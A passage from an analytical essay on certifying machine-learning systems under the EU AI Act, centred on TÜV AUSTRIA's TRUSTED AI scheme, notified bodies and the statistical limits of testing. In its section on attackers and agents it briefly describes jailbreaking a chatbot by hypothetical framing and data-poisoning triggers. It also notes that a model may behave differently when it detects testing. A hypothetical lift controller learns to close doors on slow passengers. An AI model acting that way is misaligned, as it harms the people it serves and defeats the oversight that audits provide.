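The final Act partly addresses this by requiring more than paperwork. Article 9(8) requires providers to test a high-risk system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance to suit its purpose. This is close to the scheme's minimum performance requirements. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions.

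But the provider chooses the thresholds, and Article 15 sets no figures or measurement methods. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods. Article 10 still applies the same quality criteria to training, validation and test data, including the phrase "sufficiently representative". It also allows datasets to meet the criteria in combination, which could let a provider make up for a poor test set with a good training set. Neither article mentions random sampling. The 2023 objection about test data still applies, and only the unfinished standards could now resolve it.

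There is a reasonable case for standards that regulate processes, because the Act covers lifts, exams, loans and border control, and no single error rate would make sense for all of them. A process standard can require every provider to set a threshold, justify it, test against it and react when performance drops, and an auditor can check each step. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* makes this argument for EN 18286, which it says translates legal requirements into verifiable processes. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to the standard from the start. Schweighofer and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that harmonised standards are hard to write because the technical questions are still a matter of research.

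A well-run company can follow every step of EN 18286 and still produce a bad model. The standard concerns the organisation, while a TRUSTED AI certificate reports a measurement of one system, so the two complement each other fairly well. A careful buyer of a high-risk system would want evidence of both.

### How an Austrian firm becomes a notified body

TÜV AUSTRIA could give its AI audits legal weight by becoming a notified body under the Act. A firm has to apply to the notifying authority of the country where it is established, so an Austrian firm cannot apply in Germany to get a faster decision. In the application, the firm describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it is competent to assess, using codes listed in the July amendment. To assess the lift-door camera, for example, it would need the code for lifts and probably the one for systems that process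 images and video.

Accreditation helps but is not compulsory. If a firm has a certificate from the national accreditation body, it attaches it as proof of competence; otherwise it must supply other documents. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. The firm may begin work if none of them objects within two weeks, or two months if the firm has no accreditation certificate.

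Firms that already assess products under a Section A law, such as the one on lifts, can use their existing status to assess the AI in those products, provided that somebody has checked their independence and their competence in AI. But they must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in lifts begin to apply. The Commission must publish a list of the bodies notified under the Act and the activities each may carry out, and readers can check any claim by TÜV AUSTRIA or a competitor against that list.

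Independence could be the harder condition for TÜV AUSTRIA to meet. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses. The body, its top management and its assessors may not take part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, or do anything else that could compromise their judgement, particularly consultancy. TRUSTIFAI's work preparing TÜV AUSTRIA's clients could well count as consultancy.

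The article does not expressly forbid a group from owning both a consultancy and a notified body, but it does require a structure that protects impartiality throughout the organisation. Schweighofer and colleagues list their co-author Thomas Doms under both TRUSTIFAI and TÜV AUSTRIA Holding. This would give a notifying authority good reason to ask whether the same people advise and certify a client, though it does not show that they do.

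Article 31 does not bind TRUSTED AI today, because it applies only to notified bodies and firms that want to become one. A company that may later need a notified body from the TÜV AUSTRIA group would still be wise to get help with its preparation from outside the group.

### Austria's missing authorities

As of November 2026, an Austrian applicant could not yet apply because Austria had no notifying authority to receive the application. Other countries had also fallen behind, and lawmakers cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for the Digital Omnibus.

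Under the amendment, where a product law provides for a single application covering both that law and the AI Act, the authority already responsible under the product law handles the application, unless the country names another authority. This could help an established inspector of lifts or medical devices. It does not help a firm that wants to assess only biometric systems, because no such product law covers them.

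Austria's delay in naming authorities affects providers less than assessors. An Austrian company with a biometric system may choose a notified body in any member state, unless the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities. In those cases the market surveillance authority must assess the system, and Austria has yet to name that authority.

In the meantime, the AI service desk at RTR, Austria's regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications, provides information about the Act and can help companies work out whether their systems are likely to be high-risk. It cannot designate a notified body or approve a system, and its advice does not bind the authority that will enforce the rules.

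## Whether a machine-learning system can be meaningfully certified

Whatever its legal weight, a certificate's value is limited by what an audit can establish about the system. There are good reasons to doubt that an audit can establish enough. The TRUSTED AI researchers concede several of them in their papers, but TRUSTIFAI is less open about them in its press releases.

### Failures too rare to test for

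A lift door that closes on passengers may be unacceptable even if it does so very rarely. If the camera software has a true failure rate of *p*, the chance that it makes no mistake in *n* independent test cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the tester needs to bring this chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/*p* cases without a failure. This is about 3,000 cases for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million for 1 in a million. If the software fails once during the test, the tester needs over 50% more cases to make the same claim.

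If somebody stands in the doorway 200 times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means a failure every five days. At 1 in a million, one lift fails about once in 14 years, but a group of a hundred lifts has a failure about every seven weeks. Collecting 3 million cases would take 41 such lifts a year. Even then, the cases would not be fully independent, because the same people use the same lift every morning.

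Software engineers have known for decades that testing alone cannot establish very high reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could test flight software long enough to confirm the failure rates that aviation demands. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), showing that, without other evidence, a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running as long again. The same limit applies to machine learning. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher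 than that of American drivers.

Nessler and colleagues accept that such tests are expensive. They would allow synthetic cases where a precise mathematical argument supports them, and extra sampling of critical cases can also save effort. Suppose the lift software fails only in dim light, and dim light makes up 1% of all cases. To show an overall failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the tester would need 300,000 ordinary cases but only 3,000 dim ones. The smaller sample is enough only if the software doesn't fail in other light. If it also misses children in dark coats on a dark floor, testing dim-light cases will not reveal this.

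The other option is to protect people when the model is wrong. A lift can have a light curtain as well as a camera. If each misses 1 person in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. But dirt or low sun may blind both at once, and Butler and Finelli had already objected that engineers can rarely prove such independence. Schweighofer and colleagues call it an illusion that performance tests alone can settle a system's risks, and their auditors also examine the design, the data and the fallback procedures. These checks are sensible, but they don't produce a failure rate. A TRUSTED AI test can support claims about errors that happen once in some hundreds or a few thousand cases. For rarer errors, the buyer has to rely on the conventional engineering around the model.

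### A domain described in words

A statistical test applies only to the population its cases are drawn from, and TRUSTED AI describes that population in prose. Where readers interpret the description differently, the scheme relies on how its "average informed user" would understand it. Courts use similar fictions, but a court eventually gives a binding answer, while an auditor has to guess what the average user would think.

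Two auditors would probably draw different samples. Suppose the definition covers "passengers in Austrian office buildings". One auditor films on weekdays during office hours, while the other also films in the evenings and so records cleaners with trolleys and a guard with a dog. The software detects 99% of people on foot but only 90% of trolleys and dogs. If trolleys and dogs make up 2% of the first sample and 10% of the second, the expected scores are 98.8% and 98.1%. With a threshold of 98.5% and enough cases, the software would usually pass the first audit and fail the second.

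The scheme's inequality for distribution shift also applies here. The two samples differ by 0.08, so the scores can differ by at most 8 percentage points. That bound is too loose to help when the threshold is 98.5%.

Nessler and colleagues reasonably say that informed people who had no part in the development should understand the written definition consistently. TÜV AUSTRIA could test this with little effort by having two people independently draw a sample based on the definition. The auditors would then compare the samples using the methods they already use to detect distribution shift. Schweighofer and colleagues report no such experiment.

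They also raise a related problem that they cannot yet solve. When the inputs change after certification, it may be unclear whether the domain has changed or whether the original test covered only part of it. Suppose the office building opens a kindergarten. The manufacturer may regard children as passengers, whom the certificate always covered, while the auditor regards them as new and wants another test. A careful description leaves little room for such disputes about the scratch detector, which has a fixed camera and a known machine, but the result depends more on who interprets the definition when a system deals more with people.

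### Attackers, chatbots and agents

An attacker chooses inputs that cause errors, so random sampling does not predict behaviour under deliberate attack, as Nessler and colleagues conceded in 2023. In a common attack on image software, the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps, too little for most people to notice, and searches for the change that causes the greatest error. A model can score 99% in the main test and still fail on most images manipulated in this way.

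The catalogue's separate attack tests partly answer the objection, and applicants must identify possible routes of attack and assess the available defences. But Schweighofer and colleagues report that defences are still weak against attacks designed specifically to defeat them, and that an attack developed on one model often works on another. If an attack fails, the auditors learn little about whether a different one would succeed, and the result has no p-value. The catalogue also leaves several threats to future work, including *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger in the training data.

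Chatbots make the problem worse. A lift camera receives images of whatever is in front of it, but a chatbot's user can keep rephrasing a request until the answer suits, and is then in effect an attacker. Nessler and colleagues thought it perfectly possible to test the answers to typical first prompts, for instance for factual errors or discrimination, but nearly impossible to predict what a determined user might obtain, for example by presenting a forbidden question as a hypothetical one. They also proposed requiring that a chatbot not produce unethical content unasked, which auditors could still test.

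In September 2025, Schweighofer and colleagues left the assessment of *foundation models*, general models that developers can adapt to many tasks, to future work when the model has no specific intended use. TRUSTIFAI was more confident in its December 2026 release, distributed by pressetext, writing that the scheme covers the vast majority of AI systems in use with generative models included.

The two positions are compatible if the release refers only to applications with a defined purpose. An auditor can draw test questions from the domain of a chatbot that answers questions about one manufacturer's heating systems, but nobody could convincingly sample everything a general assistant might be asked. The scheme's researchers have some tools suited to the narrower case. They have identified biases peculiar to chatbots, such as the effect of a question's wording on the answer, and they describe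 methods that generate several answers and check whether these agree in meaning. A certificate for the heating chatbot could show the manufacturer how well the chatbot serves ordinary customers. Before relying on the certificate, the manufacturer should ask how the auditors chose the questions and whether they tested anything beyond the first reply.

*Agents*, which plan a task and carry it out with other software, are even harder to certify. Each action changes the situation for the next, so a tester cannot treat the steps as independent cases. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in use.

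For AI agents, TRUSTIFAI recommends a principle it calls "Human-in-Control", under which people need not approve every step but must understand the whole system well enough to control it. In the press release *KI entscheidet. Mensch verantwortet. Jetzt Verantwortungsketten prüfen* (APA-OTS, 2026), TRUSTIFAI's managing director, Michael Weberberger, argued that companies can delegate decisions to AI but not responsibility. The company offers help with responsibilities, technical limits, monitoring and preparation for ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The release mentions no certificate for an agent. The advice is good, but help in running an organisation well does not replace the measured error rate that the scheme's founders consider indispensable.

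### Systems that keep learning

Nessler and colleagues classify AI systems by how they change after testing. A *locked* system stays the same until its maker releases a new version, which needs its own assessment. An *updated* system regularly receives new versions from a largely automatic process that people supervise. A *self-optimising* system changes its own behaviour during use as it pursues a goal.

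The TÜV AUSTRIA and SCCH group designed their method mainly for locked systems. They think an updated system could keep its certificate through a small number of controlled changes, but they advise a new assessment after that. They see no way to certify a self-optimising system, because no test can establish in advance what the system will learn. For example, a lift controller meant to reduce waiting times might learn to save seconds by closing the doors on slow passengers. In 2023 the group wrote that nobody was seriously considering releasing such systems into the world.

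Testing every version of a frequently updated model takes a lot of new data. Suppose a company retrains its model every week, wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 each time, and divides the usual 5% error allowance equally among the year's 52 tests. Each update must then pass about 6,900 new test cases without a failure, which adds up to about 360,000 cases a year. Few companies could supply that many, so in practice most versions of a system that changes weekly will run without a full test.

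It can also be hard to tell whether a system is locked. Many applications send their inputs to a model that another company runs. If that company replaces the model, the application changes even though its developer has done nothing, and the old test result no longer applies. The developer should therefore have a contract that fixes the model version for as long as the certificate is valid. A customer may also adapt a certified model to its own data. Schweighofer and colleagues do not yet know how to preserve the certified qualities when this happens, or who would be legally responsible for the result. The scheme's designers thus largely agree with their critics on continual learning, and buyers should not expect a certificate to cover a system that retrains itself.

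### What outsiders can check

TÜV AUSTRIA has published the method, the headings of the functional requirements and a selection of typical mistakes, but not the full catalogue. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to certify an existing system as an exercise. They found the TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue, as presented in the 2021 white paper, unusable because too much of it was missing. Instead, they used the AI Assessment Catalogue of the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which is publicly available in full.

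The researchers' test case was EmoPy, the emotion-recognition software in *RIOT*, an art installation by Karen Palmer. A visitor watches a film about a dangerous riot while a webcam records their face. EmoPy classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues. The software is open-source, fairly small and well documented, and emotion recognition is a sensitive use under the AI Act. But its developers had moved on to other work years before. The lead developer answered questions, but the researchers still had to make some assumptions, including about which version of the model the installation used.

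The Fraunhofer catalogue divides risk into six dimensions. The researchers rated four of them as medium for this system (fairness, reliability, data protection, and autonomy and control) and examined fairness and reliability in detail. They judged that the software worked reliably enough for its purpose but needed robustness tests and complete documentation before it could be certified. It clearly failed on fairness because nobody had defined which groups to compare or how to measure differences between them.

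Autischer and colleagues found the Fraunhofer catalogue thorough but slow, with questions that nearly repeated one another. It deals with documents and never asks the auditor to look at the code. It also gives little guidance on how to answer its questions, and they thought TÜV AUSTRIA's more technical approach could help with this. Their study was unfinished and covered one abandoned art project, so it cannot show how a paid audit works, where developers correct faults as the auditors find them. Two of the three authors work at the Know Center, which now has a competing seal. Neither limitation affects their observation that an outsider cannot carry out a TRUSTED AI audit.

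TÜV AUSTRIA is not unusual in keeping its list private. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, a paper from the 2024 SAIA symposium, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a scheme they are developing with the Swiss certifier CertX. The scheme, which they derived from 38 standards, laws and guidelines, has 139 objectives and 260 ways of showing that a system meets them. The paper prints only two of the objectives, as examples. One requires the applicant to define performance metrics and justify the choice.

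| Scheme | What outsiders can read | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTED AI | Method, headings, typical mistakes | Statistical test of the finished model |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | The full catalogue | Risk analysis and documents |
| CertX scheme | Structure, two sample objectives, names of the software tools | Objectives linked to automated tests |

The Swiss group is more open about its tools. It names the software packages behind its automated tests, and several are open-source, so other researchers can run many of the same methods. It tried its workflow on an application that classifies skin lesions and another that detects vehicles on construction sites. Like the Austrian researchers, Forster and colleagues regard language models as an unsolved problem. Unlike TRUSTED AI, their scheme did not yet cover fairness or data privacy.

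Keeping the catalogue secret does little for the quality of the test, although the certifier has a commercial reason to protect a document that took years to write. Under the scheme's own theory, developers cannot prepare for the test cases, even if they know the rules, because the tester draws the cases after training has ended. Schweighofer and colleagues want the domain definition to be precise enough for third parties to repeat the evaluation. TÜV AUSTRIA could make that possible by publishing the domain definition, the thresholds and the number of test cases for each certificate. Until it does, buyers have to ask the certificate's holder for these details.

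### Whether a seal improves anything

A seal can do harm if buyers trust it more than the audit justifies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of its kind, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. TRUSTe did little to verify its applicants, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. Sites certified by a competitor with somewhat stricter rules did better.

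Who pays the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

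There is also evidence that audits can improve AI systems. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested software from three companies that guesses a person's gender from a photograph and had done badly in an earlier public audit. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by about 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not named had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Publishing the first audit's results probably caused much of the improvement.

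Like the better examples, TRUSTED AI has auditors test the system itself. But the client commissions the audit and the public does not learn who failed, as in the worse examples. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of systems before and after a TRUSTED AI audit. The best evidence that the audits help is the list of mistakes the auditors have found. For example, a developer who learns that images from one video were in both the training and the test data can correct an error they would probably have missed otherwise.

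Weberberger defends certification by arguing that developers should not assess their own work (APA-OTS, *Sicherheit wird zum Schlüsselfaktor für KI*, 2026). He is right, although his company earns money from independent assessment. A better defence is that a limited claim, properly tested, is more useful than none. Suppose a certificate states that the scratch detector finds more than 98% of scratched parts from machine A, and that it missed no more than three of 400 new ones. A factory owner can work out what the remaining errors will cost, and can challenge the claim if the detector does worse. The TRUSTED AI method can produce such statements for narrow, stable systems, so the defence succeeds for those. If the seller shows only the logo, the factory owner lacks these figures and has little more information than visitors to websites with TRUSTe's seal had.
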